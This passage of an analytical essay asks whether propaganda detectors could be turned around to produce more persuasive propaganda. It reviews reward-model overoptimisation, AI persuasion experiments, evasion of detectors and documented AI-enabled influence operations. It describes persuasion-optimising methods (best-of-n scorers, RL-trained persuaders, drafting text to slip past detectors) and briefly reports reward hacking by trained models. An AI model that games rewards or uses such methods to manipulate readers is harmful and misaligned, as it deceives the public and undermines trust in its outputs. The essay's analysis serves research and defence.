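If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. That share shrinks as the noise grows but never turns negative. So if annotators made only random errors, maximising a detector's score would be inefficient but would not reduce what the score is meant to measure. A decline requires errors that are correlated with whatever the selection favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that the rise and fall in true reward is only one possible pattern. With some proxies the true reward falls from the start, and with others it never falls.

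A newer experiment found the same pattern with a scorer that resembles a prompted detector. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, using a weaker language model to score each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model scored answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger model's score rose until about step 240, when the answers met 31.2% of the weighted criteria, and then fell. The weaker model's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger model's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Leaving out a random part of the list at each step reduced that fall to between 16 and 18 points.

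In both experiments a model stood in for the true goal, so neither shows how people would have judged the output. But a constant bias in the stronger judge could not make one curve fall while the other rose, and Yang and colleagues also found that the late answers became repetitive and formulaic. The score of a detector that checks a text against a list of propaganda techniques can be maximised in the same way. NewsLens's scores changed when Bose swapped the underlying model, so a generator trained against it might end up fitting the quirks of one small model.

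### A pile of alarming words

A detector might learn from real news that biased sentences contain alarming words more often. Its score for a sentence could then be $\sigma(2k-3)$, where $k$ is the number of alarming words and $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as before.

| Invented text | Alarming words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The council will close two of its five libraries. | 0 | 0.05 |
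| Closing the libraries would be a disaster for the town. | 1 | 0.27 |
| The council's disastrous plan threatens every child in town. | 2 | 0.73 |
| Disaster, terror, collapse, panic, ruin, catastrophe. | 6 | over 0.99 |

The rule works fairly well on ordinary news, since few neutral sentences contain two alarming words. It ranks the first three texts sensibly. The last text scores highest but makes no claim, so it could not change anyone's view of the council. The detector's training data included no such text, so it did not learn that adding alarming words eventually stops making a text more biased.

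How close the output comes to a mere pile of alarming words depends on the method. Bayes' rule guards against this because it also takes into account how probable the text is under the generator. Choosing the highest-scoring of a dozen drafts would more likely produce a readable article with too many alarming words. Reinforcement learning with little or no penalty for departing from the original model could produce nothing but alarming words.

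Trained classifiers are less crude than this, but some reward models have similar faults. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give higher scores to answers containing apologies. The model being trained with it began to apologise persistently, until the training collapsed. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions came to use more citations and legal jargon, and its answers grew by 86 words on average, while its accuracy dropped by 43 percentage points.

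Gao and colleagues' curve compares a proxy's score with the judgement the proxy learned to predict. A detector learns to predict annotators' judgements of bias, so even the text at the peak of the curve need not be the most persuasive.

### Whether the best propaganda scores in the middle

Da San Martino and colleagues observe in their account of the competition that propaganda is most successful when the reader doesn't notice it. Some recent work on detection goes further and argues that effective propaganda must both persuade and hide that it is trying to. Obvious devices would reveal the attempt and a perfectly neutral text wouldn't persuade, so skilled propaganda must fall in between, where it is unclear whether a text is propaganda. Propaganda outlets don't label their output as propaganda, so there are no reliable examples to learn from. A skilled writer can also choose wording and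 even topics to avoid whatever a detector looks for.

This is a good reason to doubt that the highest-scoring text is the best propaganda, but it doesn't show that the text persuades least.

The argument implies that texts at both ends of the scale are weak propaganda, but it gives no reason to rank the crude text below the neutral one. It also assumes that the score measures how blatant a text is, when a classifier's score measures its confidence that the text is biased. A detector can give a slightly slanted sentence a 98% probability of bias, and a vicious one a probability near 50% because its subject was absent from the training data. The middle of the scale therefore includes both subtle texts and texts on unfamiliar subjects.

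The argument also holds only if readers notice what the detector flags. The professionals who built the corpus overlooked thousands of the passages they were looking for, so ordinary readers presumably miss more. If people tend not to recognise propaganda they agree with, an article's supporters could miss propaganda that is obvious to its opponents. A high-scoring text might then convert few people but still rouse those who already agree with it.

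Finally, some propaganda has an undisguised purpose, such as a wartime recruitment poster or the emotional polio campaign that Menzner and Leidner count as propaganda. Being obvious may make such propaganda less effective, but it can still work.

It is plausible that covert propaganda aimed at undecided readers works best with a middling score. Even then, a writer wouldn't know which score to aim for, because many ineffective texts will have the same score. If the highest-scoring text persuaded least, the detector would be more useful to propagandists, since they could avoid high scores.

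### Writing for a low score

Chen and colleagues warn that someone could do the opposite and use automated detection "to craft less detectable biased content". They did not test this, but their worry is more convincing than the one about maximising the score.

A propagandist who maximises a bias score is using it as a poor proxy for persuasion. One who needs to get an article past a particular detector wants the low score itself, so a mistaken "unbiased" verdict is as useful as a correct one. Text written to evade a classifier generally fools it more often than its test results suggest, because those tests mostly use text that wasn't written to evade it.

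However, the easiest way to get a low score is to write something neutral, and a bias score does not measure whether the intended message is still there. A writer who only minimised the score would end up with the plain sentence about the libraries. Someone has to check separately that the slant has survived, either by reading each draft or by adding another scoring model.

The explanations that come with a score may also be less helpful than they seem. Chen and colleagues compared the words their classifiers appeared to weigh most with the words experts had highlighted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the best average was 0.69, and several were below 0.5. A writer who trusted the classifiers' choices would often change harmless words. The experts highlighted fewer than two words or word fragments per biased sentence on average, so a language model told to tone down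 a text could probably deal with most of them without help.

Some ways of slanting an article don't raise a detector's score. Da San Martino and colleagues left card-stacking off both of their lists because an annotator would need outside sources to see what an article omits. A propagandist can learn of this gap from the published definitions, without running the detector. Detectors also miss many instances of the techniques they do cover; the competition winner's recall was 47%.

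Less detectable bias is therefore a concern mainly where platforms or readers use a detector to screen posts, for example when a platform hides or labels posts above a certain score. A propagandist with unlimited access to the same detector could check drafts before posting them. If no platform or reader uses the detector, a low score does not help the propagandist.

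## Whether text chosen by a scoring model persuades people

A direct test of inversion would use a bias detector to choose among drafts, show the chosen drafts to readers, and measure how far the readers' opinions moved. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues used a scoring model to choose a chatbot's replies and measured the effect on the people chatting with it. Unlike a bias detector, which learns from annotators' labels, their scoring model learned from changes in people's opinions.

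### A scorer that learned from changed opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues' study, published in *Science* in 2025, consists of three online experiments with British adults. The reported total of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 different people, some of whom took part in more than one experiment. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model that argued for an assigned position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and 19 models argued for positions on 707 issues.

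To build the scorer, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They trained it to predict how much a person's opinion would change, based on the conversation so far. In the later experiments, the chatbot used best-of-n selection at every turn, drafting 12 or 20 replies and sending only the one the scorer rated highest. The researchers also fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most successful conversations.

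| Method | Models | Effect without it (points) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the scorer | Two open-weight Llama 3.1 models | 7.3 | +2.32 |
| Choosing replies with the scorer | Developers' own chat models | 9.8 | +0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | Two open-weight Llama 3.1 models | 7.3 | +0.26 (not significant) |

The smaller Llama model, which can run on a laptop, gained the most in practical terms. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the scorer raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with limited computing resources could use this method to build highly persuasive systems. The computing may be cheap, but the scorer needed tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants and measurements of their opinions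 before and after. Someone might be tempted to use a published bias detector instead because it costs nothing by comparison.

The scorer helped the developers' own chat models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, much less. It made no measurable difference to them in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference. They also think their method understates what a scorer could do, because all the drafts at a given turn came from the same instruction, so the scorer couldn't choose between, for example, a reply full of statistics and one that told a story.

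### How much a scorer can add

The benefit of selection depends on how much the drafts differ in persuasiveness and on how well the scores follow those differences. If scores and true effects both follow a normal distribution, keeping the top-rated of $n$ drafts raises the average effect by

$$G = m_n \, \rho \, s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects in percentage points, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a draft's score and its true effect. $m_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.85 for 3 drafts, 1.63 for 12 and 1.87 for 20, so the benefit of each extra draft soon becomes small.

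An earlier experiment gives a rough value for $s$. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues, and tested them in a survey of 25,982 people. After allowing for the issue and the model, the messages' effects had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. With that spread and 12 drafts, the formula gives these gains:

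| Correlation between score and persuasion | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 5.6 points |
| 0.4 | 2.2 points |
| 0 | none |
| −0.2 | a loss of 1.1 points |

Current models' drafts probably vary less than this, because some of the 24 models were small and wrote incoherent messages. A smaller spread would shrink the gains and losses in proportion.

The formula does not include the detector's accuracy. A detector could agree with annotators every time and still have a $\rho$ of zero, in which case the best of a thousand drafts would be no more persuasive than the first. If $\rho$ were negative, selection would make the propaganda less persuasive, unless the propagandist noticed and kept the lowest-scoring draft instead. Training the scorer on changed opinions, as in the *Levers* study, is a way to make $\rho$ positive, but training it on labels of rhetoric does not ensure this.

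### Whether manipulative wording persuades

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for a bias detector, but several experiments compare the rhetoric in a text with its effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro when it had instructions to pursue a hidden goal using particular manipulative devices. Others talked to the same model when it had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive and was given no instruction to manipulate. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

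The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but the number of manipulative devices it used did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while instilling doubt and portraying some group as outsiders were associated with more. Jose and colleagues' detector marks six techniques, including appeal to fear and doubt. A score that rises with either of these would therefore reward both a device associated with less change in belief and one associated with more, and the two would partly cancel out.

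These are correlations within conversations, so they may not show the devices' effects. If a model appeals to fear mainly when someone is already resisting, fear will be correlated with failure without causing it. Akbulut and colleagues also found that results differed between countries and between subjects, so a single value of $\rho$ is unlikely to fit all propaganda.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5 instead of only at the start and end. Another language model rated each message for its use of logic, emotion and authority. In the main text-based group, emotion and logic had no clear link with the final change in opinion, and appeals to authority had a negative one. The group had only 32 conversations, too few to rule out a moderate effect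 of emotion, but a reanalysis of 750 conversations from an earlier study showed the same pattern. These results suggest that appeal to authority, one of only two propaganda techniques in Huang and McKeown's fake news generator, may not make text more persuasive.

One result suggests, however, that emotional language may persuade some people even if it makes little difference on average. When Moore and colleagues grouped people by how their opinions changed over the conversation, those who shifted substantially had received more emotional messages than those who barely moved, after adjusting for their starting opinions.

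In a 2024 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar for single messages. A message's length, readability, and shares of moral and emotional language did not reliably predict how persuasive it was. The only good predictor was whether the message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that often failed at this persuaded nobody, while models that nearly always managed it were persuasive. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but it covers written messages of 150 to 250 words, which are closer to news articles than chats are.

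These results suggest that a detector's score correlates only weakly with persuasion, and that the correlation could be positive or negative. A useful correlation could still exist for a particular technique and audience, but a propagandist would have to test messages on people to find it, and the results would be better training data for a scorer than any set of bias labels.

### Facts, accurate and otherwise

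The best predictor of persuasion in the *Levers* study was the amount of information. The most persuasive of the eight instructions, to concentrate on facts and evidence, also led models to make the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise.

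The number of claims explains only a small part of the scorer's effect. With the scorer, the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Unless each claim added much more in those conversations, the scorer was mostly selecting replies for some other quality. Emotive wording could be part of it, because the researchers counted claims but not propaganda techniques. Running a propaganda detector over the replies the scorer chose and rejected would be an easy way to check.

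Claims were also less accurate when the models made more of them. The same version of GPT-4o had 62% of its claims rated accurate under the information instruction, compared with 78% under the others. Using the scorer lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points, while the fine-tuning that failed to make them more persuasive raised it by about 5. To test whether falsehood itself persuades, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. The model became no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. But the instruction increased its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test of how more serious lying would affect persuasion.

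Later work suggests that the advantage of facts is less general. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused the information instruction word for word in two American experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, they measured how much a conversation raised the share of people who supported a position on immigration or the minimum wage.

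| Model | Basic instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 points | 15.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 points | 12.7 points |

The gains for Claude, Gemini and Grok are small enough to be chance, but GPT-4.1's loss is too large to be chance. Averaged over the four models, the information instruction made no clear difference. Newer models may already argue from evidence, so the instruction would change little, but that would not explain why it made GPT-4.1 worse.

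Even if the information instruction is not always best, these experiments suggest that a generator can persuade without loaded language. The models' arguments and factual claims changed many people's minds. Much of the argument was one-sided by design, since each model had to defend a position and was not required to mention opposing evidence. This resembles card-stacking, which Da San Martino and colleagues' lists leave out. A detector trained on those lists would give a low score to a calm, selective and partly inaccurate argument, so anyone choosing drafts for a high score would tend to discard it.

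The experiments leave much unknown about emotive propaganda. None of the eight instructions in the *Levers* study asked a model for name-calling, flag-waving or appeals to fear, so the study did not compare those devices with facts under the same conditions. The participants were also paid, and most stayed in the conversation well beyond the two-turn minimum. On social media, by contrast, an article first has to get someone's attention, and alarming words in a headline may help with that even if they convince nobody. A propagandist may also want to make supporters angry enough to share a post or vote, and an average change in opinion would not measure that.

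### Articles instead of conversations

Most propaganda articles are static, whereas the scorer in the *Levers* study chose replies to a particular person during a discussion. *Levers* also included people who only read a 200-word message. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 points, and a conversation by 2.9 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. The researchers did not use the scorer to choose static messages, so its gain of 2.32 points may not carry over to articles. A conversation of several turns gives a scorer more chances to help than the one it gets with a single article.

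Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, started with six short articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had linked to Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic, giving it a sentence or two with the original article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as models of style. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults read some of the articles and said whether they agreed with a statement of each one's main point, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Their answers on topics they had not read about served as the control.

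| What respondents read on the topic | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited request | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from an edited request | 52.7% |

These increases are much larger than those for messages in the *Levers* study, but the two are not comparable because Goldstein and colleagues counted how many people agreed, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. A small shift in everyone's rating can move many people from neutral to agreement. Most Americans also know little about sanctions on Syrian medical supplies, one of the other topics, so a single article may have been the only information many respondents had.

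The last row comes closest in this research to choosing propaganda articles by their effect on readers. But Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles using the same answers that produced the 52.7%. Some articles did well partly by luck, so a new group of readers would probably agree with them less often. A propagandist could test three articles on one sample of people and publish the winner, but should expect a smaller gain than the last row shows.

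The smaller improvement, from 43.5% to 45.6%, came from having someone read the 18 articles and remove the two that never made the intended point, which required no test on readers. This fits the finding from the 720 messages that keeping to the assigned position explained persuasiveness better than moral or emotional wording did. A bias detector can't replace the person who checked the articles, because it has no information about the point each article was supposed to make.

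Only 38.7% of respondents found the original propaganda articles trustworthy, yet reading them nearly doubled agreement with their claims. People can apparently distrust an article and still be persuaded by it, at least when they are asked immediately afterwards. So an article with a high detector score might still persuade readers, even if they trust it less.

### Larger and newer models

An alternative to choosing among drafts is to use a better model to write them. For single messages, this brought diminishing returns in 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each doubling of a model's size increased persuasiveness by only about 0.9 points. The leading models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. Size no longer had a significant effect once the researchers allowed for how reliably each model wrote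 a coherent message on the assigned side of the issue. The leading models already did this perfectly, so making them larger could not improve it.

The trend was similar in conversations. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, ten times as much training compute was associated with an extra 1.59 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by more than twice as much, 3.50 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after its initial training. The later version was also considerably less accurate. This routine update made more difference to persuasion than the researchers' purpose-built scorer, although OpenAI was presumably not trying to make the model more politically persuasive.

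The results of comparisons with human writers have changed as models improved. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, including the one by Goldstein and colleagues, with 17,422 participants in total. It found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations). But the results varied a great deal between studies, which used models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The type of model, the format and the subject together seemed to explain most of that variation. However, with only 12 results, a statistical model with several factors can fit well by chance.

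In newer experiments, models have persuaded people more than humans did. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, conversations with a chatbot about immigration raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a human campaigner's video. An earlier study with Claude 3.5 had found no such difference. The first experiment compared formats as well as persuaders, because the chatbot usually wrote more than 600 words to each participant, while the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) removes much of that problem by having both sides use text chat. Over 16,088 conversations, models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. In one of the paper's experiments, those experts were professional political canvassers.

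Ordinary models have improved, so an inverted detector has to beat a higher standard. In 2021, a propagandist using GPT-3 could gain from discarding the articles that missed the point. Current models rarely miss it, and they can argue at length with a reader who objects. The *Levers* scorer, which learned from the right kind of data, added only 0.63 points to the developers' chat models of early 2025. A detector trained on annotators' labels would have to predict persuasion better than that scorer to add more by the same method.

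### Training generators to persuade

Fine-tuning may work better than the failed attempt in the *Levers* study suggests. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a model fine-tuned on persuasive data changed attitudes by 0.178 on the study's scale, compared with 0.103 for the model it started from, an increase of 73%. That starting model had been trained on conspiracy material, so some of the gain may have come from correcting its poor persuasiveness. The *Levers* researchers, by contrast, started from models they had trained for ordinary conversation.

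In the same study, preference optimisation on paired responses then produced no further improvement. One possible explanation given in the paper is that learning which of two responses is preferred is not the same as learning which one changes more minds. This objection applies even more strongly to a bias detector's score.

Testing every draft on people is slow and expensive, so some researchers train generators on simulated listeners instead. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It tried to persuade a second, larger Llama model, which then chose a stance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The reward was

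$$r = v(a) - \hat{v}(\mu_0)$$

where $v(a)$ is the score of the stance $a$ that the listener chose and $\hat{v}(\mu_0)$ is the score to expect from its initial beliefs, $\mu_0$. The persuader earned a positive reward only if it moved the listener beyond that starting point. About 2,700 debate topics and claims were enough for training.

Cheng and You then tested the persuader on listeners it had not trained with. These are the average shifts on the seven-point scale over three rounds of conversation:

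| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The improvement carried over to the other two listeners, which suggests that the persuader had learned more than the quirks of one model. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Before any training, the same persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama. No single listener in the table is equivalent to people, and the experiment doesn't estimate how far the trained model would move them. Cheng and You asked 45 people to read conversations and judge the listener's changes of mind, and the judgements were broadly favourable. That supports the claim that a simulated listener reacts plausibly, but the study didn't measure whether the 45 people were persuaded themselves.

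There is some reason to doubt that simulated listeners are good stand-ins for people. Cheng and You cite earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's ratings of persuasiveness agreed poorly with people's. Moore and colleagues compared simulated conversations with human ones they had recorded. About half of their participants hardly changed their minds, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then partly shifted back. Ordinary language models told to play a listener did not reproduce this pattern, and a naive persuader swayed them too easily. A language model judging how human each conversation looked gave these simulated conversations 65 out of 100 and the real ones 80. A simulated listener that tracks a small network of related beliefs scored 81, although another model's score does not prove that it behaves like a person.

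Swapping one simulated listener for another also changed which leading model appeared most persuasive. A generator trained on a gullible listener could therefore learn arguments that work only on that listener, much as one trained on a detector could learn to overuse alarming words. Still, a simulated listener's output is at least about opinions, and anyone able to run a detector can usually run one of these small models on the same computer.

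## What influence operations use in practice

No known influence operation appears to have used a bias detector to write its propaganda, but this is only limited evidence that none has. Outsiders learn how these campaigns work mainly from the material they publish and from AI companies that catch them using the companies' products. A propagandist who ran a detector on a private computer would leave no trace in a company's records and probably little in the text. Investigators have recovered some of the instructions that one operation gave its language model. These are better evidence because they show what the operators thought they had to specify.

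### Instructions left in CopyCop's articles

The instructions come from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads fabricated or reworked news, largely through a network of news-style websites called CopyCop. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, both published reports on the operation in 2025. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 French articles from 84 of the operation's sites with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from 12 French press sources over the same 12 months.

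The sites' operators did not proofread carefully, and on 50 of the 84 sites at least one article contained text from the operator's exchange with the model. Icard and colleagues used another language model to find these leaks and assign each affected article to one category. In this classification, 115 articles contained the first model's comments on its own task, such as a note that the original story did not mention President Macron. Another 81 contained text presenting the model as an expert, usually with more than 30 years of experience, and most of these were on a single site. The remaining 42 contained stray English. The total was 238 articles, or 9% of the collection, but nobody compared this count with one made by human readers.

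One article was published with the model's ten-point checklist of how it had followed its editorial instructions. Half of the points cover reusing someone else's article, such as translating it, changing the wording and removing the names of other media. The other half cover the political line, which was to condemn particular leaders and institutions, praise one leader, and include a domestic grievance where the story allowed one.

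No point on the list names a propaganda technique. The operators told the model whom to attack and let it choose the rhetoric, much as Jose and colleagues gave their models a thesis and asked for propaganda. Propaganda techniques still appeared in the articles. One about thefts of expensive bicycles accuses Macron's government of ignoring the problem, "thereby exacerbating an already critical economic situation", which Icard and colleagues class as a mixture of exaggeration and appeal to fear. An instruction to condemn the government and bring in the economy could produce that sentence without a detector, although it isn't certain that this article was written from the instructions on the list.

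The two collections also differ on several measures:

| Measure | CopyCop | French press |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation score (share of sentences with a quotation) | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Subjectivity | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Objectivity | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another article | nearly 10% | 2.5% |

The subjectivity and objectivity scores come from VAGO, a program that looks for vague and opinionated words from fixed lists and compares them with names and other factual details. The CopyCop articles scored lower on objectivity in 19 of 20 topics. They were also vaguer and more negative, and according to one of the sentiment models, they became more negative towards the end.

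VAGO is close to a simple bias detector, so its scores roughly indicate whether anyone optimised the articles for such a tool. The gap in subjectivity is only 0.06, and selecting or training hard for a high score would probably have produced a larger one. The gap in quotations is much more striking, but a detector of loaded language or name-calling would not register it.

Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators applied one fixed specification across the collection. This is plausible, but the full checklist appeared in only one article, and the remaining evidence is how well its points match the collection's averages. For instance, they connect the low quotation score with the instruction not to mention other media. That instruction would remove references to newspapers, but it would not require a model to omit what a minister or a witness said. Thin sourcing may also be normal for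 such sites. The earlier study *Exposing propaganda* found adequate sources in 35% of 100 articles from another set that Viginum had identified, compared with 80% of mainstream ones. Icard and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the effects of machine writing from those of propagandistic intent.

### The models behind the articles

Insikt Group believed that the operators ran their own copies of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model. Its main candidates were a standard version with 8 billion parameters and two modified versions of the same size that no longer refuse requests. Icard and colleagues tested this with a method based on the observation that language models change machine-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it. They had seven models rewrite articles from both collections and measured how much of each article survived:

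$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{single-character edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

All three Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less than the press articles, as Insikt's theory predicts. But so did Mistral 7B and a model built on it, neither of which anyone had suspected, and the difference was largest for Mistral. Google's Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference. The test therefore supports the theory that CopyCop used Llama 3, but it can't distinguish Llama models from Mistral models.

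Either way, the operators seem to have used small models that were already old by 2026. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) left open whether propagandists would do better to build special models or use general ones. If Insikt is right about the modified versions, CopyCop's operators customised their model only by choosing one modified not to refuse requests. That modification makes a model more obedient but doesn't teach it anything about propaganda.

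### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

AI companies see a different part of the work because their records include everything an operator asks for, even tasks that never lead to a published article. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they wrote reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content. They also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently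 didn't know who they worked for. The operators did use ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

Their most successful campaign hardly depended on writing. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures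 how far a campaign spreads. It had never before disrupted an operation at that level. The operators needed an email that a school would believe, and a text full of propaganda techniques would have been less convincing.

The Iranian operators relied more on ChatGPT's writing. They invented seven journalists and used the model to polish long articles and prepare pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026 they placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The same operators and model did much better when someone else's publication carried the text. This comparison is rough, because articles and comments differ in other ways and not all of a publication's followers read a given article. Getting published was also easy in some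 cases. NPR notes that anyone can post in the section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where one of the fake journalists appeared.

OpenAI observed that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including use by state propaganda institutions. Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that Iranian state propagandists had Anthropic's model Claude draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles. None of the influence operations used Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic chose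 its cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse.

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and judges this by speed, scale and depth. By that measure, an operation could gain a lot from a language model but nothing more from adding a detector. An operation can also become much faster without reaching more readers.

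### One site before and after AI

The best evidence on what a language model adds comes from DCWeekly, a website that BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed network. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used the site's adoption of generative AI to test whether such tools help a real campaign. The study examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Output doubled, and the articles remained about as persuasive.

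The result was good for the site's operators, who got twice as many equally effective articles after switching to AI. But an inverted detector is supposed to make each article more effective, and the study reported no such gain. The study compares one site with its own past, so other changes at the site could have affected the results in either direction.

In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed AI-assisted campaigns for the research company Graphika. They write that researchers had expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated, and report that operators now produce material faster and on a larger scale. They call this material "AI slop" in their subtitle. If operators are satisfied with slop, they are unlikely to want a tool that fine-tunes the rhetoric of each draft.

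### Where a scoring tool would fit

A detector's score would be most useful to an operation that already generates several drafts and compares them. In *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025), Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, showed that one person could build such a system. Olejnik ran small open-weight models on a powerful laptop and gave them personas with a political position, a tone and a style. The models kept to their personas and expressed the assigned views more strongly in an exchange than in a single reply, especially when told to defend them. The design of the persona and the rules around it affected the output more than the choice of model did.

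Olejnik describes several degrees of automation. In the semi-automatic version, one model writes drafts and an evaluator scores each for relevance, tone or fluency. A simple program keeps the best and queues them for posting. This is best-of-n selection. In his tests, the evaluator was Qwen3, a general-purpose model. Someone could replace Qwen3 with a bias detector or add one as a second evaluator, but unlike Qwen3, a classifier trained on biased sentences can't judge whether a reply is on topic and in character.

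The fully automatic version also has a component that measures which posts work and adjusts later ones. This feedback comes from the audience, not from annotators, though a post can collect likes without changing anyone's mind. Olejnik's feasibility study doesn't document an operation that runs this way or report measurements of the effect on readers' opinions.

Companies such as OpenAI can detect and ban operators who use their services, so he expects serious operators to run models locally, where threat reports will seldom catch them. The absence of a tactic from those reports is therefore weaker evidence that nobody uses it. The Russian and Iranian accounts show that some state-linked operators still use commercial services, but CopyCop fits his prediction. If a campaign does use a detector to rank drafts, it is more likely to be one that runs its models locally and escapes these reports.

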